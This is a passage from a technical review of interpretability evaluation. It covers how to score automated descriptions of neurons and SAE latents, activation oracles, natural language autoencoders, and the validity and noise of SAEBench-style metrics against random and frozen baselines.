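Another response is to allow powerful maps but test them more strictly. In an additional experiment on the IOI task, Sutter and colleagues trained the map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, and the IIA was low. The map had evidently learned what to do with particular names and had not found a general variable for their order. The ordinary test set hadn't exposed this because its new sentences reused the training names. A researcher who claims to have found a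 variable for word order should therefore test the map on words held out from training, since the variable shouldn't depend on which words are used.

Researchers had the same argument years earlier over probes, when some worried that a large enough classifier could learn a property itself instead of reading it from the activations. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang suggested also training the probe on arbitrary labels, and distrusting it if it learns those nearly as well. Others reported accuracy together with the probe's complexity. Sutter and colleagues consider that debate unresolved, but both ideas apply to these maps too. Their own results are more informative as a curve than as a single score, because the map size needed for a perfect IIA shrank as the 410-million-parameter model trained. An untrained network can match a trained one, but it needs a larger map.

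Without such comparisons, a gain from a more flexible map is hard to interpret. Arad and colleagues report that non-linear projections improved scores on the causal-variable track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The benchmark's private IOI test at least uses names that don't appear in the public data.

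## Scoring written descriptions of features

Researchers can't tell which description of a latent is best from swaps between inputs or from the scores for attribution graphs, so they need a way to score the description itself. They can debate descriptions of a few dozen latents by looking through pages of examples, but for a hundred thousand they usually have one language model write the descriptions and another score them.

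### Predicting activations from words

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced this procedure at OpenAI. GPT-4 reads passages that show how active a neuron is on each token, and writes a short description such as "days of the week". GPT-4 then gets only the description and some text, and guesses the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the real activations $a_t$ and the guesses $s_t$:

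$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

The score is 1 if the guesses rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and about 0 if the description doesn't help. This method, called simulation scoring, turns a description into a prediction that can be wrong. A vague description like "abstract concepts" gets a low score because it doesn't help anyone guess which tokens activate the feature.

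OpenAI released descriptions and scores for all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had a description that scored at least 0.8. A later count puts the number at about 1,700, still under 1%. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, and most of the neurons with high-scoring descriptions were not very interesting. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description, but people still wrote better descriptions.

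A score can be low because the neuron responds to several unrelated things, because GPT-4 missed the pattern, or because the description is right but too hard for GPT-4 to apply. A high score shows only that the description predicts when the neuron is active, not what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron could help later layers predict a capital letter, or it could count sentences, and the description "full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

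### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of computation because a model has to guess a number for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo and colleagues proposed five scores that take less. The two most relevant here are detection and fuzzing. In detection, a judge model reads the description and a set of whole passages, and picks out the passages that activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge has to separate the passages where the marked tokens activate the latent from those where they don't. According to *Open Source Automated Interpretability for Sparse Autoencoder Features*, detection requires the judge to read and write less text than simulation does, and a smaller model can do it reliably.

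These scores can also distinguish descriptions that are too narrow from ones that are too broad. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, uses the example of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, and "the word 'stop'" is too broad. Suppose a test has 100 passages that activate the latent, 30 with "don't stop" and 70 with "won't stop", and 100 that don't. Precision is the share of the judge's picks that activate the latent, and recall is the share of activating passages that the judge picks.

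| Description | Passages without activation | Judge's picks (right + wrong) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" | 60 contain "stop", as in "bus stop" | 30 + 2 | 94% | 30% |
| The word "stop" | 60 contain "stop", as in "bus stop" | 100 + 60 | 63% | 100% |
| The word "stop" | Random text, 1 contains "stop" | 100 + 1 | 99% | 100% |

The narrow description is almost always right when it predicts activity, but it misses most of the latent's activity. The broad description scores anywhere from mediocre to nearly perfect, depending on which inactive passages the researcher chose. Random text rarely contains inactive passages that resemble active ones, so it rarely exposes a label that is too broad. EleutherAI points out that simulation scoring has the same bias towards recall, since a simulator that marks "stop" in every context can still get a high correlation.

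Another of the five, intervention scoring, tests whether the effects of changing a latent are interpretable. Paulo and colleagues found that this accounts for features that the other scores miss. For example, a latent that makes the model output "during" might become active after many unrelated phrases, so a description of its inputs would score badly even though its effect is simple.

### Checking the best descriptions

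In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the description covers and on nothing else. To test the first part of the claim, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. To test the second part, they searched a large body of text for whatever activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether it fitted the description.

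On average, precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class but not on "Thursday" in one about groceries. It was also active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence that mentions no day. Among these high-scoring descriptions, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A weak correlation is unsurprising because the simulation scores range only from 0.8 to 1, but it means that a description scoring 0.95 was no more reliable than one scoring 0.8.

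The gap between the two tests comes largely from sampling. The simulation score used ten passages per neuron, five that activate it most strongly and five at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the description "years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description covers is wrong, but the error appears only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance is

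$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

so the description would get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time. Their test looks for "2001" on purpose. It is also a stricter test in another way, because it counts any activation above zero, while OpenAI claimed only that a score of 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity. Some of the descriptions that failed may be adequate for that narrower claim.

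The wording of the descriptions makes it even harder to say what counts as an error. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". A judge who thinks "related food items" includes pasta will score the description differently from one who doesn't.

Huang and colleagues also treated the descriptions as causal claims. If a neuron represents years, copying its value from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. They ran these interchange interventions on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses, time expressions and places, concepts that cover about 80,000 of the descriptions. For each task, they ranked neurons by how well the relevant description had scored, swapped the values of the top few percent together, and compared the result with swapping the same number of random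 neurons. The two groups did about equally well on most tasks, though neurons for numbers did somewhat better than random ones.

A single neuron may be too small a unit to change an answer, and the researchers found no task on which one was enough. But they also chose sets of neurons by checking which ones were active on the relevant words and quiet elsewhere, and those sets had far larger effects. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. Some sets of neurons therefore mattered, but the descriptions were a poor guide to finding them.

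### The same scores from random weights

SAE latents are supposed to be easier to describe than neurons, and they do tend to get better scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether such scores depend on the model having learned anything. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained separate SAEs on five versions of each:

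- the ordinary trained model
- the model at initialisation, before any training
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but keeping the trained vectors that turn tokens into activations and activations into logits
- a control, in which the trained model receives fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so that the same word looks different every time

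Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 latents sampled from each SAE and judged them by fuzzing. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the judge rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near 50%, the score expected from guessing. Detection gave similar results. The randomised versions did noticeably worse in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as model size increased. The small-model result fits an earlier finding by Anthropic researchers that description scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

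A random network can score this well because it still represents each word consistently. Every "stop" starts out as the same vector, and the random layers turn it into another vector that an SAE can pick out. The resulting latent is active on "stop", the description reads "the word 'stop'", and the judge correctly scores it highly. In the control, "stop" has no consistent vector, so there is no such pattern to describe.

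Heap and colleagues explored this with toy models. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$ with most entries of $z$ at zero, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $(WD)z$, which is also a sum of a few directions. The multiplication therefore preserves the structure in the text. Random layers with a nonlinearity also seemed to add sparsity. The experiments don't determine which effect matters more in a transformer.

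The versions did differ in how many distinct tokens each latent responded to. For each latent, the researchers took the share $p_v$ of its total activation that fell on token $v$, within its strongest examples, and calculated the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

With logarithms to base 2, a latent that is active only on "stop" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models it tended to be lower and did not rise. But it was also consistently high in the control, whose latents are meaningless, so high entropy is a sign of abstraction only when the description also scores well.

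The result shows that an SAE can get a high average score without having found anything the model learned. The descriptions may still be correct, since "the word 'stop'" may be exactly right for a latent in a random network. SAEs may also find more in trained models than in random ones, and Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim otherwise. They tested one family of models, one collection of text and one model for writing descriptions. Even so, ranking SAEs by their average score, as benchmarks such as SAEBench do, may be misleading, because an SAE could raise its average by learning more latents for single words.

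### People as the standard

People can score the descriptions instead, but this is expensive and their answers are also noisy. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen (2026) budgeted about $2.20 to score one description of one neuron in a vision network, with three paid raters and 180 images. The expected error in the resulting correlation was still 20–25%, depending on how the ratings were combined. At that price, scoring one description for every neuron in GPT-2 XL would cost about $676,000.

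Experts have already worked out what the components of several circuits do, so published research seems to offer better labels without new labeling work. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried using the experts' labels as an answer key. They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that receives a circuit's components and some prompts, runs its own patching experiments, and describes what each component does. GPT-5 then matched each description to one of the experts' labels. Across six circuits, the agent did fairly well, but no better than a single call to Claude that was given a fixed set of results.

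Some of the disagreements were problems with the key. In the IOI circuit for Pythia-160M, experts had labelled one head a "previous token" head. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so the researchers checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text. The head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label might still be right for IOI sentences, but an agent that reported the inconsistency would have lost a point.

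Haklay and colleagues found a similar problem in a circuit that tracks which object is in which box. A large group of its heads had the label "value fetcher", meaning that they find the right object and copy it to the output. The researchers tested every head in the group on 500 examples. They checked whether it attended most to the right object, whether its output favoured a wrong one, and whether replacing its output made the right answer more likely, which would mean that the head had been reducing that answer's probability. Several heads did not behave as the label implies.

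A correct answer key is still a poor test if it appeared in the model's training data. When asked directly, Claude could list the IOI circuit's heads by number and role, and GPT-5 also showed signs of having memorized the circuit. The researchers tried to measure how much memorization helped by mixing the experimental results with shuffled ones. Scores barely fell until shuffled results made up more than about 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. Claude was therefore using the experiments to some extent, but its steady scores at lower noise levels could come from memorization or from picking out the real results despite the noise.

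Haklay and colleagues also score groupings without an expert. They swap the weights of two heads and measure how much the model's predictions change, which should be little if the heads do the same job. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when swaps within a group change the predictions less than swaps with the nearest other group. For the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, the experts' groups scored 0.21, random groups −0.28, and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. For a circuit that recalls the colours of objects, the experts' groups scored only 0.02. Like the scores for attribution graphs, this score does not assess the labels, only whether the right heads are grouped together.

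### Models that describe activations in prose

Some recent methods train a language model to read activations directly, without the page of examples. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models to take another model's activations as part of their prompt and answer questions about them. They tested these models on questions with known answers, such as what secret word the other model was hiding, and made the tests very different from the training data.

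*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem with such tests, which it calls text inversion. Suppose an oracle receives an activation from the question about the legs of the animal that spins webs, and answers that the model is representing a spider. The oracle may have read "spider" from the activation, or it may have reconstructed the question and solved it itself. Its accuracy would be the same in both cases, but in the second it would answer "spider" even if the model had never represented one.

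Natural language autoencoders avoid the need for known answers. Because nobody knows what an activation encodes, as Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, researchers can't check a description of it directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, therefore train one model to describe an activation $h$ in words and a second to rebuild it as $\hat h$ from the words alone. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

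$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

The score is 0 for always guessing the average activation $\bar h$ and 1 for perfect reconstruction. Both models first learn from Claude's summaries of the text, which brings the score to 0.3–0.4. Training for reconstruction then raises it to 0.6–0.8.

This resembles simulation scoring, except that these two models train together and can come to use words in their own way, whereas GPT-4 had to interpret a description as an ordinary reader would. Researchers tested this in *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum. They trained two pairs on a 7-billion-parameter model, one in the normal way and one starting from summaries in which Claude had tried to make every statement false. The normal pair reached 0.70 and the other 0.68, although 99.3% of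 the second pair's claims about the text were implausible. Training for reconstruction lowered the normal pair's share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

One explanation is that reconstruction depends mostly on a small part of each description. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and a pair trained only on the paragraph about that word still reached a reconstruction score of 0.67. The researchers used a small model and little data, and they counted a claim as plausible if it was true of the text, even if it might not be true of the activation. But the two measures also diverge in Anthropic's version for Claude Opus 4.6, which has a lower reconstruction score (0.61) but makes plausible claims much more often (64% for broad themes and 24% for details).

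Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions contain false claims, and advise trusting themes and repeated claims more than specifics. Among other checks, they tested whether editing a description would change the model's output. When Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet about a carrot, the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted both versions of the description back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activation. The model then stopped rhyming with "rabbit" about half the time, and mostly used "mouse" or "house" instead.

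In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that, well before writing any Russian, the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. That led the researchers to look through the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language.

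## Scoring sparse autoencoders

Even if every latent had a good description, the SAE might not have divided the activations into the right pieces. Researchers have no list of the model's true features to compare the latents against, so they judge SAEs by proxy metrics. Researchers who propose a new design usually show that it beats earlier ones on a few of these metrics, and others then build on it. If the metrics rank SAEs wrongly, a whole line of work can build on the wrong designs.

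### Reconstruction and sparsity

The oldest proxies come straight from the training objective, which is to rebuild each activation accurately from only a few latents. Explained variance, the score that researchers also use for natural language autoencoders, measures how close the SAE's reconstruction $\hat x$ comes to the activation $x$, with 1 for a perfect match. Sparsity is the average number of latents that are active on a token, written

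$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\#\{i : z_i \neq 0\}\,\right]$$

An SAE that can use more latents at once will usually reconstruct better, so researchers compare explained variance at the same $L_0$.

They also test whether the reconstruction is good enough for the language model to work with. They put $\hat x$ in place of $x$, let the model carry on predicting text, and calculate

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

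where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ is its loss with the activation set to zero. If these are 2, 2.4 and 10, the SAE recovers 95% of the loss. As with causal scrubbing, the percentage looks impressive partly because the bottom of the scale is so bad.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an infinitely wide SAE could give every possible activation its own latent. Such an SAE would have an $L_0$ of 1 and perfect reconstruction, but it would only be a lookup table of activations.

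The pressure for sparsity can also distort latents through feature absorption. Suppose one latent stands for "starts with S" and another for "snake". Both should be active on the word "snake", but the SAE can activate one fewer latent by adding the "starts with S" direction to the snake latent and leaving the general one off for that word. The general latent then works on most words that start with S but fails on a few, and a reader would not guess the exceptions from its top passages.

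### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench is a suite of eight metrics that has become the standard way to compare SAEs. One of them is loss recovered, and another tests whether researchers can remove a model's knowledge of a subject such as biology. The other six are meant to measure the quality of the latents more directly.

| Metric | What researchers do | What gets a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Find the one latent (or the few) most related to a labelled concept, such as a text's language, and train a probe on it alone | The probe is accurate |
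| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a probe for profession on data in which profession and gender always go together, then set the latents most related to gender to zero | The probe stops relying on gender and gets more professions right |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Train a probe for each of several professions, then set the latents most important to one of them to zero | That probe gets worse and the others don't |
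| RAVEL | Copy some latents' values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" | The model places Paris in Japan but still thinks that people there speak French |
| Automated description | Have a language model describe each latent and predict from the description which passages activate it | The predictions are accurate |
| Feature absorption | Check whether the main latent for a first letter is silent on some words while other latents do its work | There is little absorption (a lower value is better) |

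RAVEL's score is the average of a "cause" score, which measures how often an edit changes the attribute it should change, and an "isolation" score, which measures how well the edit leaves other attributes alone. *RAVEL* (2024) introduced the test to compare five families of interpretability methods, and a version of distributed alignment search performed best. The task is harder for an SAE because it is trained without information about which attributes matter.

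Karvonen and colleagues applied the suite to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that better reconstruction did not reliably bring better scores on the other metrics. The clearest example was the Matryoshka SAE, whose nested dictionaries are trained so that the first few thousand latents have to reconstruct the activation without the rest. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse than others at reconstruction, but at typical levels of sparsity they had the best scores on five of the eight metrics, including absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. Researchers who looked only at explained variance would have rejected them. But the higher scores are evidence for Matryoshka SAEs only if the other metrics are valid, and the suite has no right answers to check them against.

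### Tests with known features

Board games provide a partial answer key. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used two small language models trained on written records of chess and Othello games. These models see only lists of moves, but they internally track the position of the pieces. A good SAE should therefore have latents for properties such as "there is a knight on f3", and a computer can check whether each property holds at every move. For a catalogue $\mathcal{G}$ of such properties, the researchers defined

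$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}} \max_{i,\,t}\, F_1(i, t; g)$$

where $F_1(i,t;g)$ is the F1 score of latent $i$ as a detector of property $g$, counting the latent as on when it exceeds a threshold $t$. If a catalogue has two properties and the best latents for them score 0.9 and 0.5, the coverage is 0.7. A second metric tests whether the latents together are enough to reconstruct the whole board.

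The catalogue is the main weakness, and the researchers acknowledge that both metrics depend on their preconceptions. The Othello model seems to store pieces as "mine" and "yours", so an SAE that found exactly what the model uses would score poorly against a catalogue of black and white pieces.

With synthetic activations, researchers know every feature because they made them up. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of them with varying strengths. The researchers then trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct $L_0$. For each true feature $f_i$ they looked for the most similar decoder direction $d_j$, the direction that a latent adds to the reconstruction:

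$$\text{recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \cos(f_i, d_j)$$

In the more realistic of two settings, where some features were far more common than others, all four SAEs reached an explained variance of about 0.71. But TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active latents for each activation, recovered 43% of the features, while Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered only 7–9%.

Almost all the recovered features were among the most common ones, because the features differ so much in frequency. The most common feature is active in about 6% of the activations and the rarest in about 3 in a million. With the distribution that the researchers chose, the most common 9% of features account for roughly 60% of all activity, and the rarer half for less than 1%. An SAE can therefore miss the rarer half and lose almost no explained variance. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to find a rare but dangerous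 feature, because learning it would barely improve reconstruction.

Rarity can't explain the results in the simpler setting, where every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the task was possible. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 (counting a cosine above 0.8 as a match), although its explained variance was about 0.67.

These experiments show that a high explained variance doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the features. Explained variance may still be useful for ranking SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a set of synthetic activations whose features are correlated with each other, as a language model's probably are. With 20 active latents, the designs came in the same order on both measures:

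| Design | Explained variance | Average similarity to the true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 |

Matryoshka, which did so well on SAEBench, is last in both columns. Either SAEBench measures something other than how well features are recovered, or these synthetic activations are a poor model of real ones.

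### Autoencoders with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used random baselines instead of an answer key. Heap and colleagues had randomised the language model and found that description scores hardly changed. Korznikov and colleagues left the language model alone and randomised part of the SAE, in three ways:

- **Frozen decoder.** Each latent's output direction is random and never changes. The SAE learns only when to activate it.
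- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The output directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- **Frozen encoder.** The pattern that each latent responds to is random and never changes. The SAE learns how strong the match must be to activate the latent, and what the latent then adds to the reconstruction.

They reasoned that if the metrics reward learned features, an ordinary SAE should easily beat all three. The main comparison used BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an $L_0$ of 160, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

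| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The best frozen version scored 0.87 on automated description, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. The frozen versions also produced latents with convincing labels, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

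The paper's main claim is that the baselines match trained SAEs on description (0.87 against 0.90 for the SAEs), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). Each baseline score comes from the baseline that did best on that metric, which was the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for editing. No single baseline comes that close on all three metrics. The frozen decoder is far behind on editing, and only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents had a description score above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5.

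The researchers repeated the experiment with a second design, a later layer of Gemma 2, and a layer of Llama 3 8B, which gave 30 comparisons between a trained SAE and a frozen one. The trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21, and on editing in 20. Each version had only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the two are equally good.

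Some of the ties on editing probably mean very little, because the trained SAEs scored barely higher than an edit that changes nothing would. Such an edit would score 0 for cause and nearly 1 for isolation, or about 0.5 on average, and the trained SAEs scored about 0.53 on Llama 3. One frozen version that had learned nothing, with an explained variance of 0 and probing accuracy of exactly 50%, still scored 0.485.

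### How much a frozen autoencoder can learn

One objection is that these baselines are only partly random, since either the encoder or the decoder is frozen and the other is fully trained. If the trained half can make up for the frozen one, a good score could reflect real learning.

The objection is strongest for the soft-frozen decoder, which gets most of the best scores. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of its directions could line up with a given feature is below $10^{-315}$, and conclude that it must work by making tiny adjustments to random directions. But a direction can be useful without lining up exactly. Since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, a vector that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma 2's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only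 about 0.02, so a soft-frozen latent can move a long way towards a feature.

The researchers also tried stricter limits. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, while scores fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 for probing and from 0.73 to 0.68 for editing. That limit still permits a cosine of 0.31 with a new direction, but the result suggests that probing and editing depend less on the exact directions than reconstruction does.

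An untrained SAE is a cleaner control. Chanin tested one on the same layer of Gemma 2, with a random encoder and decoder and a threshold set to give the usual number of active latents. He also tested a trained SAE after shuffling the decoder directions among its latents.

| Version | Probing with five latents | Automated description | RAVEL | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
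| Shuffled decoder | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Fully random | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

The fully random SAE is clearly worse on every metric. The partly frozen ones scored between 0.55 and 0.73 on RAVEL, far above the fully random SAE's 0.29, so they had evidently learned a lot. This comparison is only rough because the SAEs in the two studies differ in size and training. The results from Korznikov and colleagues therefore don't show that SAEs are no better than random ones, and the researchers describe their paper as a criticism of the metrics, not a verdict on SAEs.

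The criticism of the metrics holds despite the objection. Shuffling the decoder ruins an SAE's account of what each latent contributes to the activation but leaves probing and description scores unchanged, because those scores depend only on when a latent is active. This also helps to explain why a frozen decoder does so well at probing. Although 0.74 is well below 0.86, someone who saw only the 0.74 might take it for the score of a mediocre SAE. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

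They recommend that anyone proposing a new design should train the three frozen versions alongside it and report the gap on each metric. That seems sensible, and adding a fully random SAE would show how much of each score an SAE can get without any training.

### Noise in the benchmark

Even a metric that measures the right thing is of little use if its noise is larger than the differences between SAEs. In the same audit, Chanin ran SAEBench's metrics five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed. He included sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

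Suppose that two SAEs each get one run of ordinary sparse probing with a single latent. The standard deviation over the five repeats was $s = 0.009$. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. Because five repeats give only a rough estimate of $s$, the multiplier for 95% confidence comes from the $t$-distribution with four degrees of freedom, and is 2.776 instead of the familiar 1.96. The smallest reliable difference is therefore

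$$2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times 0.009 \approx 0.035$$

If one SAE scores 0.72 and the other 0.74, the gap could easily be noise. The same calculation gives very different results for other metrics:

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated description | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
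| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

On TPP, a single run can show that an SAE is better only if it scores nearly twice the average. The 0.03 gap between trained and frozen SAEs on probing is also too small for a single run to detect. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three runs, which helps, but a metric this noisy can still make a trained SAE and a frozen one look alike when they aren't.

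### Agreement with true features

To test whether the metrics measure SAE quality, Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on SynthSAEBench. He matched each SAE's directions one-to-one with the true features and used their average similarity as the measure of its true quality. He then built artificial versions of three of SAEBench's tests and checked whether better SAEs scored higher. One test, for example, measured whether a probe on the latents could detect when feature 1,347 was active.

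Sparse probing did reasonably well. For features that the SAEs were large enough to learn, its rank correlation with quality was between 0.48 and 0.87, depending on the task and the number of latents. But it couldn't distinguish good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 latents, almost every SAE was over 99% accurate at detecting single features, although their real quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

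TPP had a correlation of −0.03 with SAE quality at its standard setting, which removes 10 latents. It agreed better with quality when the task concerned features that the SAEs were too small to include. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 when it removed 10 latents and −0.64 when it removed 500, so the choice of setting can reverse a ranking. Even at the standard setting, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

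This test could not cover RAVEL or automated description, because artificial activations have no text to describe and no language model to edit. There is therefore less evidence that those two are valid, however repeatable they are.

### Telling similar autoencoders apart

A valid metric should also rise as an SAE trains. Chanin saved 28 snapshots of each of four SAEs during training on Gemma 2 and scored every snapshot. Scores on most metrics improved steadily. TPP and SCR scores got worse over training when 500 latents were removed, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. SCR scores also declined at the metric's standard setting for two of the four SAEs.

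He concludes that nobody should use SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs, and that sae-probes is the most reliable of the metrics he tested. This affects some earlier conclusions, because SCR and TPP are two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs came first in SAEBench.

Those four SAEs were deliberately very different from each other. Researchers more often compare small variations of one design, so Chanin also trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in a single setting, each from three random starting points. For every metric, he divided the variation in the scores into three parts and calculated

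$$\text{share} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{snapshot}}}$$

where $V_{\text{variant}}$ comes from differences between the four variants, $V_{\text{seed}}$ from the starting points, and $V_{\text{snapshot}}$ from changes during a training run. Pure noise would give a share above 0.20 less than once in a thousand tries.

Only seven of 34 scores passed that mark. Four were basic measures taken from the SAE itself, including explained variance and the fraction of latents that are ever active. The other three were RAVEL and sae-probes with one and with five latents. For ordinary sparse probing with one latent, the choice of variant accounted for 5% of the variation. On nine of the 34 scores, a different variant did best from each of the three starting points, which is no more than one would expect if the best variant were random.

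The four variants may be equally good, in which case a metric should not separate them. Their order by explained variance was the same from every starting point, though, so they differ in some way. However, the measures that best separate similar SAEs are mostly ones that can be high even when an SAE has missed most of the features.

Published comparisons still rely on very small gaps. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) reports probing accuracies of 0.767 for a BatchTopK SAE and 0.768 for a Matryoshka SAE, with RAVEL scores of 0.729 and 0.731 respectively. These differences are smaller than the paper's margins of error, so they give no reason to prefer either SAE. A third method's RAVEL score of 0.696 is low enough to count as a real difference.

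### Attempts at repair

To improve the metrics, Chanin mostly suggests doing more of what sae-probes does, with many more datasets and more carefully trained probes. That would reduce noise but wouldn't guarantee validity.

Others have gone back to human labels. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, start from images that people have labelled with attributes such as "striped belly". For each attribute, they look for a small group of latents such that at least one is active whenever the attribute is present. They allow groups because an SAE may have one latent for stripes and another for bellies. The quality of the match is an $F_1$ score, and they subtract the score that an untrained SAE gets by the same procedure:

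$$\Delta\text{MatchScore} = \text{MatchScore} - F_{1,\text{untrained}}$$

Subtracting the untrained SAE's score matters because a larger dictionary has more latents and so matches more attributes by chance. If a trained SAE scores 0.60 and an untrained one of the same size scores 0.45, the adjusted score is 0.15.

A latent could still match "striped belly" by detecting leaves, because striped birds tend to appear against them. The researchers therefore made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as the same bird with a plain and a striped belly. When the belly changes from plain to striped, the latents matched to stripes should switch on and those matched to plain bellies should switch off. Larger dictionaries improved the matching but tended to do worse on this second test, so the extra matches were often not very meaningful.

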